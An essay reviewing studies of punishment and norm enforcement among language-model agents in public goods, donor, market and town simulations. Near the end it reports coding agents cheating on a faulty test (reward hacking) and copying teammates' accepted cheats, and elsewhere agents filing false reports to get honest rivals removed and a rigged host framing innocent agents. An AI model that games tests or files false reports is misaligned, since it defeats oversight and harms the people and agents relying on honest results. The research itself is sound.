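The simple learner in the four-player pot game stopped free-riding only after sixteen fines. An agent built on a large language model can read in the rules that a deduction point will take 3 tokens from it, so it could start contributing before anyone has fined it. The model has also been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, very likely including papers about these experiments. Its weights usually stay fixed during play, so only the text it is given changes from round to round. That text typically lists recent contributions and earnings.

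A language model has no built-in score to maximise during the game. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, use the word "stake" for anything an agent acts as though it cares about. The prompt can supply a stake, for example by instructing the agent to maximise its points, and training can supply others, such as a tendency to act as though other people's approval mattered. A fine can change behaviour only if it affects some stake. Anagnou and Salge warn that a model may respond to a sanction with an apology and a promise and then carry on as before, so experimenters have to look at what agents do after they are sanctioned.

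### Agents that would rather reward

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted the experiment in which Gürerk and colleagues let people choose between groups with and without sanctions. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. Every agent then received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could keep or spend on punishing or rewarding one another. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1. The agents couldn't talk, and they received new labels every round.

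If all seven agents join the same group, each contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to its owner, so an agent gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20. If each of the other six assigned that agent one punishment token, it would lose more than it gained.

In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The last five rows show reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

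| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riding | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
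| o3-mini (low) | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The reasoning models contributed less, and three of them free-rode often. The other two, o3-mini on its low and medium settings, mostly contributed about half of their tokens whatever happened. The rows average five runs, except those for o1-preview and o3-mini (high), which come from a single run each because those models were expensive.

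Every model rewarded more than it punished. The people in Gürerk's experiment did the opposite, with 1.66 punishments for each reward. Rewards here are plain transfers, while each punishment token destroys 4 tokens in all, so an agent's average earnings per round should be

40 + 0.6 × (average contribution) − 4 × (punishment tokens each agent assigns).

Without punishment, the Llama agents' contributions would have earned them 51.2 tokens per round each, but they earned 46.8, which suggests that each agent assigned about one punishment token per round. The GPT-4o agents contributed 5 fewer tokens and still earned more, because they hardly punished. The o3-mini (high) agents earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

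It isn't clear from the study whether sanctions made agents contribute, because the agents could always join the sanctioning group. In a side test, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cut the fine from 3 tokens to 1, and Llama contributed 18.8 tokens on average. When they tripled the fee instead, it contributed 18.5. These results suggest that the threat had little effect on Llama's contributions, though each variation was run only once.

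The agents also had to explain their decisions, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories. The models whose cooperation grew or held up gave a cooperative argument for 92% of their contribution decisions. o1-mini did so for only 28%, and for about another 28% it cited the advantage of free-riding. One o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". The stated reasons match the models' choices, though they may not be what produced them.

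### Contributions that fall when fines arrive

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the four-player pot game with and without punishment, a comparison missing from Guzman Piedrahita's design. The agents were six versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The game lasted ten rounds and used the same prices as Herrmann and colleagues' human experiments.

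The option to punish raises people's final-round contributions from about 3 tokens to about 15. In all six models, it lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Teo gives no margins of error for these differences, so the smallest may be due to chance, but no model came close to the human increase.

Some of the models also punished the wrong agents, those that contributed more. In the versions with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents received about half a unit more punishment for each extra token they contributed. There was no clear pattern in the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion, and the largest model punished low contributors more. Revenge, a motive in people, doesn't seem to explain this, because agents that had just received more punishment didn't then assign more. Two of the three models that targeted high contributors were already doing so in the first round, when they had nothing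 to avenge. Teo thinks these models pick out whoever is most conspicuous, but treats the pattern as provisional because it changed a good deal with the wording of the prompt.

Teo tested whether the word "punish" itself discouraged the agents by changing only the name of the sanction and keeping the prices fixed. Agents could "deduct" from others, "charge" them fees, "assign points" to them or "punish" them. The table shows average contributions in the final round.

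| Parameters | No sanction | "Deduct" | "Charge" | "Assign points" | "Punish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

In three of the four models, contributions were higher under the harsh label "punish" than under the milder ones. Teo concludes that the cost of the sanction lowers contributions and the connotations of its name don't. The claim about cost fits the table, where 15 of the 16 figures with a sanction are below the figure without one. But the name clearly matters in some way, even though the direction of its effect couldn't be predicted from the meanings of the words. For the model with 14 billion parameters, changing the label moved contributions by 4.8 tokens, more than twice the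 effect of introducing deductions.

There may be a simpler reason the fines did no good. The contribution prompts that Teo prints mention neither the punishment stage nor any fines the agent has received. If agents in the punishment condition read only these prompts, they decided how much to contribute without knowing that anyone could fine them, and they saw a fine only as an unexplained drop in earnings. They would then have been in much the same position as independent learners, with only ten rounds to learn. People in the human experiments, by contrast, knew about the punishment stage before they contributed.

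Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found a similar result in a wider range of models. Twelve open-weight models, each small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, played the same game with the same prices. Punishment clearly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could compare play with and without it, in the worst case by 53% of the endowment. In the median model, agents punished in 97% of runs and spent 2.5 points per agent per round. The more a model's agents spent on punishment, the further their contributions tended to fall (a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models), and the two models that never punished were the only ones whose contributions didn't change.

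Bin Tareaf takes this to mean that the agents react to punishment in the opposite way from people. That is possible, but the correlation compares whole models with one another, and falling contributions could also have led to more fines.

These agents also had less need of punishment than the people in the human experiments. People typically start by contributing about half of their tokens and drift down towards 15%, and punishment helps mainly by stopping that decline. Most of Bin Tareaf's models also started near half, but of the eleven with complete data, seven contributed more as the game went on and only one contributed less. Four ended at 97% or above without any punishment, so a fine could hardly raise their contributions, though it could still lower them.

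### A handful of fines in a donor game

An earlier paper, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), also found that the effect of punishment varied between models. Twelve copies of a model start with 10 units each and meet in pairs. In each pair, one agent, the donor, may give up some of its units, and the other receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, but the donor sees how generous the recipient was in the previous round, and how generous the recipient's partner in that round had been in the round before. After twelve rounds, the half that earned the most survive, and newcomers write their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This continues for ten generations.

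Vallinder and Hughes found that, without punishment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only one of the models they tested whose groups became more cooperative over the generations. They then let donors spend any amount to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's wealth.

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect on final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Higher |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Slightly higher, still very low |
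| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Much lower |

The Gemini groups lost wealth because donations double in value, and wealth that a fine destroys early can't grow through later donations, as in Rockenbach and Wolff's experiment with people.

The gain in the Claude groups is harder to explain. The Claude agents punished only about four times in roughly 7,200 encounters, across five runs of ten generations, so the fines themselves can't have done much. The threat may have helped, since agents were warned in the prompt that others might punish them too. Luck is just as plausible, because there were only five runs and they varied widely. In the version without punishment, the three Claude runs that opened with average donations of 50% or more became cooperative, while the two that opened at 44% and 47% did not. Slightly more generous opening strategies could therefore have produced the whole improvement.

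The Claude agents could also punish without spending anything, by giving less. One strategy from the tenth generation cut its donation to any recipient that had given away less than 24% in the previous round.

### Punishing the punishers

Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, asked whether agents that can talk would develop Axelrod's metanorm of punishing those who don't punish cheaters. Seven GPT-4 agents each took a test worth about 50 points, either honestly or by cheating for about 30 more. Everyone then learned who had cheated and discussed it. During the discussion, any speaker could give up 20 points to fine another agent 90, about three times the gain from cheating.

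The prompt assigned each agent a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness, such as "5 out of 7". Only agents with high levels of both traits punished often. This result partly measures how well GPT-4 plays an assigned character, so it doesn't show how readily the model would punish without one.

The ten discussions among bold and vengeful agents varied widely. In two, nobody punished anyone. In two others, a cheater fined an honest agent for punishing another cheater. In two more, almost everyone had cheated, and agents who punished cheating were themselves punished because the others thought they were disturbing the peace.

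Horiguchi and colleagues call this a kind of metanorm. It is a second-order rule like Axelrod's, but it works in the opposite direction, protecting cheating by making enforcement harmful to the enforcer. It seems closer to Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can sustain any behaviour in a group. The payoffs Horiguchi and colleagues list may have encouraged this rule. Every defection in Axelrod's game hurt all the other agents, but cheating here doesn't seem to hurt anyone else, so the agents had little reason to stop it.

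In another experiment, the higher-scoring agents passed on their traits over 40 generations. Punishment rose at first and then stabilized, and both traits stayed near intermediate values. When the traits were short written personalities instead of numbers, cheating died out quickly in two of five trials and remained common in another.

### Rules from a vote and rules from a search

The agents in these studies decided case by case whether to punish. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) looked at whether agents would make punishment a rule. Six agents running GPT-OSS-120B played a public goods game, a resource-gathering game on a grid or a trading game. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two rules, and a majority vote decided which to adopt. In a separate condition, an evolutionary search produced the rules beforehand. A language model repeatedly revised candidate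 sets, and the search kept those that scored well in simulation.

The search found rules for the public goods game that used costly punishment. These rules instructed agents to contribute all 10 tokens each round, to announce that they would, and to spend one token punishing anyone who had contributed less. Niranjani and colleagues report that no agent proposed a costly punishment rule in 30 runs of voting, ten in each game. They suggest that a self-governing group is reluctant to adopt sanctions against its own members.

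That explanation doesn't fit the rules the agents adopted. In 29 of the 30 runs they voted for penalties, such as a 5% cut in the resources of anyone who contributed too little, but they never wrote a rule requiring an agent to give up its own resources to punish another. They left enforcement to an authority that didn't exist, and nothing in the simulation carried out the cuts. This resembles second-order free-riding, although the agents may just have been imitating the many human rulebooks in which someone else enforces the rules.

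The contest was also uneven. Only the ten public goods runs had an action designed for fining others. The instructions for the search described that action, and the instructions for judging candidate rules included whether punishment was "strategic rather than wasteful". The printed prompt for proposing rules doesn't mention the action, though the agents had read about it in the game. They also had a reason not to use it, because the simulation eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds, and paying to punish makes an agent poorer.

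Groups with the evolved rules scored 0.472 on a measure of wealth and stability in the public goods game, compared with 0.376 for the voting groups and 0.336 for groups without rules. Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of this advantage to punishment, but they did not test the evolved rules with only the punishment rule removed. The evolved rules also required agents to contribute everything, and the agents obeyed. When the researchers changed the game so that each contributed token shrank to 0.75, these groups kept contributing and came last.

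The detailed results suggest that groups with the punishment rule punished least. The clearest evidence comes from a version where the pot is multiplied by 1, so that contributing neither creates nor destroys wealth, and fines are the only way described for a group to lose it. A group that never punishes should score 0.75 for wealth, because eliminated players stop earning. The groups with evolved rules averaged 0.75, the voting groups 0.73 and the groups without rules 0.65. Niranjani and colleagues state that there was no punishment in any of these runs, but it is hard to see what else could explain the missing wealth, and the overall scores of the groups without rules are also lower than they would be without a deduction for punishment. If fines do explain the loss, the agents without rules were quite willing to fine one another and lost about an eighth of their wealth as a result.

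### Prompts, payoffs and remembered experiments

These studies differ in too many ways to average their results. Vallinder and Hughes instructed agents to maximise their final wealth and added that only the best half would survive. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses the four-player game with a prompt that makes each agent's personal score its "sole objective". An agent with that instruction has no reason to punish anyone in the last round. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stated no goal, though their prompts showed agents their total earnings. Teo's neutral prompt stated no goal either. An agent in those games can punish a free-rider at a loss to itself without disobeying its instructions.

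The games also differ in how much one unit spent on punishing destroys, which was 2 units in the donor game, 3 in most of the others and 4.5 in the cheating game. This difference probably matters less than the prompts, because Llama's contributions changed little when the amount did.

Even details that carry no information can change how a model behaves. Bin Tareaf found that listing the two actions in a prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points for one model, Qwen3-14B. Behavior varies just as much between models. Without punishment, the two smallest Qwen3 models were contributing everything by the end of the public goods game, the next larger model was contributing half, and the largest was contributing nothing.

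The evidence supports the fairly general claim that giving language-model agents the option to punish doesn't reliably raise cooperation the way it often does among people. The evidence is much weaker for current systems, because the models in these studies are older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. Bin Tareaf warns that the benchmark doesn't establish how frontier models behave. Li and colleagues tested newer models in their simulated shops, but the environment imposed the sanctions, and no agent had to give up any of its own payoff to punish another. The free-riding of the early reasoning models is a particularly uncertain guide to current systems, since it varied so much between o1-mini and o3-mini.

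A more basic objection is that the models may recognise the game and repeat what their training data contained about it. Anagnou and Salge think this is likely when a prompt begins "You are participating in a public goods game", as Guzman Piedrahita's did. When the game was presented as a community project, Llama behaved much the same, but free-riding by o1-mini fell from 69% of choices to 46%. Only the story changed, so a model might still recognise the game from its payoffs.

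Bin Tareaf used a better test, changing the payoffs so that the well-known behaviour no longer earned the most points. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other can reject the offer, which normally leaves both with nothing. People tend to reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf gave the second player 40 points for rejecting, so it should reject anything less. Only one of the twelve models did so consistently. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if applying the human threshold from memory. In a prisoner's dilemma altered so that cooperating always earned more, the same model cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds, as players of the ordinary game often do.

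Memory of this kind can't easily explain the results on punishment. A model repeating the famous experiments would fine free-riders and contribute more under threat, and the models that Teo and Bin Tareaf tested mostly did neither. Memory could explain o1-mini's arguments for free-riding, which match the textbook prediction for selfish players. But the literature contains both that prediction and the experiments that contradict it, so a model could be recalling published work whichever way it behaved. Bin Tareaf also found that a model's ability to name a game when asked didn't predict how it played.

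Bin Tareaf describes altered payoffs for the other games but not for the one with punishment. An equivalent test for that game might make contributions harmful to the group, tell agents plainly who can fine them, and measure whether they still punish whoever contributes least.

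## Reporting and removing rule-breakers among language-model agents

In the public goods games, an agent had to pay to fine a free-rider. On a shared platform, an agent can instead report a rule-breaker, and a common procedure decides on the penalty and imposes it. The reporting agent gives up only what filing the report requires, which may be nothing. This gives agents less reason to leave punishment to others, but they can also use false reports to get innocent rivals penalized.

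Suppose 16 agents compete for the votes of 64 users. If they share the votes equally, each gets 4 per round. If one agent gets another removed by reporting it, each of the remaining 15 gets about 4.27. The reporter gains as much from removing an honest competitor as a dishonest one.

### Reports against competitors

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tests this kind of reporting in three simulated settings. In the first, agents write advertisements and simulated users vote for their favourites. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and simulated users pick the better answer. In the third, up to 20 agents fish in a lake that starts with 3,000 fish and collapses if fewer than 100 remain. Each setting has written rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Agents can report one another in any of the 15 rounds, and a removed agent earns nothing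 from then on.

Half of the agents in each group were bad actors. Some were copies of a Qwen3 model that the researchers had trained further on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. Others had prompts ranging from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to abuse the reports.

The simplest procedure removed every reported agent. Among the advertisers and chatbots, the badly trained agents filed many false reports, though nobody had trained or instructed them to. As a result, rule-abiding agents disappeared almost as fast as rule-breakers. In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that greedy fishers reduce what everyone can catch later, so even a selfish agent gains most by reporting them. Agents instructed to win at all costs reported less selectively, and their false reports ended the fishery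 within three rounds.

Agents overuse free reports for the same reason that they overused tagging in the commons game, but here the target never comes back.

### Making false reports costly

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four procedures that were more robust. In all of them, a small language model checks whether the reported agent broke a rule, and that agent is removed only if the model confirms the violation. With checking alone, an agent whose report is not confirmed can file another. A harsher version removes any agent whose report is not confirmed, including honest agents that made a mistake.

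The other two procedures give each agent a reputation, equal to

(2 + accurate reports) ÷ (3 + accurate reports + false reports).

Each agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, and its reputation is the weight of its reports. The model checks a target only when the reports against it add up to at least 2/3, so a new agent can trigger a check alone. After one false report, the agent's reputation falls to 1/2, and its next report can trigger a check only in combination with another report against the same target.

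Under this formula, two accurate reports make up for each false one, so an agent could keep its starting reputation while a third of its reports were false. The escalating version prevents this by counting the first false report as 3 false reports, the second as 6 and the third as 9. An agent then needs 6 accurate reports to restore its starting reputation after one false report, and 36 after three. Out of 300 reports, an agent could make 100 false ones and keep its starting reputation under the simple formula, but only 9 under the escalating one.

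The table shows how well each procedure singled out rule-breakers. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random.

| Procedure | Ads, bad training | Chatbots, bad training | Fishery, bad training | Ads, told to abuse reports | Chatbots, told to abuse reports | Fishery, told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
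| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Simple reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Escalating reputation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Removing false reporters worked best against agents with instructions to abuse the system, because those agents filed so many false reports that they were removed, but it did worse than chance among the badly trained chatbots. Escalating reputation came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad actor, so it's the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect. It also needed less checking than the check-first procedure in 8 of the 12.

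These scores count an agent as a rule-breaker if GPT-5-mini found that it had broken a rule at any point in the run. Removing an agent just before its first violation would count as a mistake, so the scores may understate how well the faster procedures worked. The scores also measure only who gets removed, not whether the remaining agents behave better. Agents see a list of those removed but get no direct feedback about the reports, so they have little to learn from, and these procedures, like tagging, may work mostly by exclusion.

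### A mediator, a court and paid sanctions

A platform can also try to make cheating impossible. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares this approach with several kinds of punishment in a simulated market. The 18 traders all run on DeepSeek-V3, with instructions to maximise their own utility. Each can produce one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit, and gains 3 for each unit it consumes of the other two. A trader that makes two units and swaps them for one of each good it needs has a net gain of 4 for the round. It can also cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own.

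After 50 of the 200 rounds, the researchers added four programmed traders that always cheat. They added four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150.

Traders could talk in every version of the market. In the version with sanctions, a trader could also give up 1 unit of utility to take 3 from someone else. In the version with a court, filing a complaint used up 1 unit, and the court checked the complaint against a public record of trades. A guilty trader lost 5 units and the victim received 3, while anyone who filed a false complaint lost another 2. Using the mediator took no utility. If both sides handed a trade to it, it carried out the exchange as agreed and neither could cheat.

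| Mechanism | Charge for using it | Utility per honest trader, rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | None | 359 | 1,556 |
| Cutting ties and finding new partners | None | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator that fines and suspends | None | 318 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | – | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | None | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | None | 283 | 1,105 |
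| Complaints court | 1 per complaint | 206 | 852 |
| Paid sanctions | 1 for every 3 taken away | 189 | 685 |

Ng and Shen conclude that prevention works better than punishment. The mediator did best, but the regulator's fines and suspensions also left traders slightly better off than talk alone. Cutting ties with a cheat, which is also a kind of punishment, came second. The two mechanisms that did worst, the court and paid sanctions, were the only ones that charged traders for using them.

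Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for sanctions to second-order free-riding, but that can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had paid for sanctions, traders should have earned about as much as with talk alone, but they earned much less. The gap was already about 2.6 per trader per round in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheats arrived. If each trader had spent about 0.65 per round on sanctions, the fees and fines would account for the whole gap. The traders may therefore have punished one another too much.

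The explanation for the court has the same problem. Ng and Shen say that the filing fee and the risk of a fine discouraged traders from using it, but a court that nobody uses shouldn't make them poorer. A real victim also had good reason to complain, since winning brought a net gain of 2 and the court could look up the trade.

Each mechanism was run only once. When Ng and Shen later tested the mediator against saboteurs controlled by a language model, the first version of the saboteurs raised honest traders' utility from 1,556 to 1,773. Ng and Shen think the saboteurs added useful trade, but single runs may also vary that much. If so, the small differences in the middle of the table could be due to chance, though the shortfall under paid sanctions is much larger. The strongest saboteurs, which spread distrust between honest partners and made offers in bad faith, reduced utility under the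 mediator by 13.3%.

### Refusing a crime or proving it afterwards

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared prevention and deterrence more directly, in a simulated town. Ten agents running on a Grok model could choose from 39 actions, including four crimes (punching, intimidating, stealing and arson). In the prevention condition, the software refused all four. In the deterrence conditions, the software allowed them, but victims and witnesses could report them, and a proven report led to a sanction. Reports were proven either by witnesses, with success rates taken from Australian police statistics, or by a signed record of every action.

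In the first set of deterrence runs, agents had to walk to the police station to file a report, and few did. The researchers then repeated the deterrence conditions but let agents report from anywhere. The table shows totals across five runs of each condition.

| Condition | Crimes | Crimes per town per day | Reports | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 12.7 | 3 | 0 |
| Witnesses, police station only | 267 | 17.8 | 43 | 17 |
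| Signed record, police station only | 260 | 17.3 | 11 | 11 |
| Crimes refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Witnesses, report from anywhere | 154 | 15.4 | 50 | 21 |
| Signed record, report from anywhere | 118 | 11.8 | 39 | 36 |

The record raised the share of reports proven from 42% to 92% when agents could report from anywhere. Even then, crime was only slightly below its level without enforcement. (That comparison is rough, because the later runs lasted two days instead of three.)

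Sanctions didn't stop the main offender. An agent called Anchor, which was told in its profile to create conflict, committed 86% of the crimes in the later runs and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Sanctioned agents typically committed another crime within an hour of game time. Reporting was also risky, since offenders committed 32 crimes in these runs against agents that had reported them. This is much like the retaliation that made people reluctant to punish free-riders.

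Hyland-Wood and colleagues take the result as a sign that punishment doesn't work on such agents the way it does on people, but by their own figures a perfectly rational offender would have carried on too. Intimidating someone gained an agent 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. When proof is certain, intimidation loses an agent influence on average only if others report more than 38% of cases, and they reported about a third. When proof depends on witnesses, they would have to report more than 78%. The other nine agents may have responded somewhat, since they committed 28 crimes with witnesses and 11 with the record. However, their prompts also differed between the two conditions, because only agents in the record condition read that a reported crime is always proven.

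Prevention, by contrast, always stopped the listed crimes because the software refused every action on the list. But the researchers had to know in advance which actions to list. In an earlier test that allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also acknowledge that their system can't judge whether a permitted message is hostile or misleading.

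So the evidence that prevention beats punishment comes from settings where software controls every action and can recognise the harmful ones. Recognising them is harder with Ye and Steinhardt's advertisers, because a deceptive post and an honest one are the same type of action. A platform would have to judge the content of every post before publication, using the same fallible model that now checks only reported agents. In the fishery, software could easily refuse catches above a quota, but someone would first have to decide how much each agent may take. People in the commons experiments had trouble agreeing on this unless they could talk.

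### What onlookers learn

A sanction can also influence agents that only hear about it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation called for certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt also mentioned a fine of $2,400 and unlikely audits, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance with a strictly worded rule fell from 100% to 34%. It seems to have treated the fine as a low price for breaking the rule. With a more neutrally worded rule and the same weak enforcement, news that another company had been fined raised compliance from 12% to 80% for Gemini and from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model, hardly responded. These were single decisions about a hypothetical fine, but they are some evidence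 against the claim that language models in general ignore deterrence.

Rejecting a violation may discourage imitation less if other agents can still see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave teams of coding agents a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, though the penalty may have added little to the effect of the reversal. Early warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more. When the record didn't label the cheat as accepted, one warning cut the number of agents that cheated from 61 of 80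 to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

### Without an honest referee

Every procedure described so far depends on an honest referee to check reports, complete trades or keep the record. Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed this assumption in their last study. They divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the platform, which blocked crimes and judged reports. When that organisation was honest, no crimes occurred in five runs.

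The researchers then programmed the host to cheat for its own side. It let its own agents commit crimes, erased the evidence and filed false reports against agents of the other two organisations. Over five runs, its agents committed 71 crimes, and the host upheld none of the 42 complaints about them. It upheld all 55 of its own false reports, each of which led to a sanction on an innocent agent.

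The victims didn't seem to notice that complaining was useless. Agents of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and nobody proposed removing any of the host organisation's agents. Voting may not be much of a safeguard either. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of language-model agents elected managers who could punish them. They replaced the manager in only 4 of 75 elections, though many of those groups were cooperating well and had little reason to make a change.

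Giving each of the three organisations its own copy of the record did protect the honest ones. An action took effect only if every organisation other than the agent's own accepted it, and a report counted as proven only if every organisation other than the accused's found the crime in its copy. The same cheating then produced no crimes and no false convictions. The cheating could hardly have succeeded, because an honest organisation always had to agree.

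Two of the three researchers designed the record system and all three designed its rules, although they registered their predictions in advance and published every run. They tested only one way for an organisation to cheat. Every other organisation has to accept an action, so each can also block its competitors' legitimate actions. The cheating organisation in the study never tried this because the researchers had it apply the rules honestly to everyone else.
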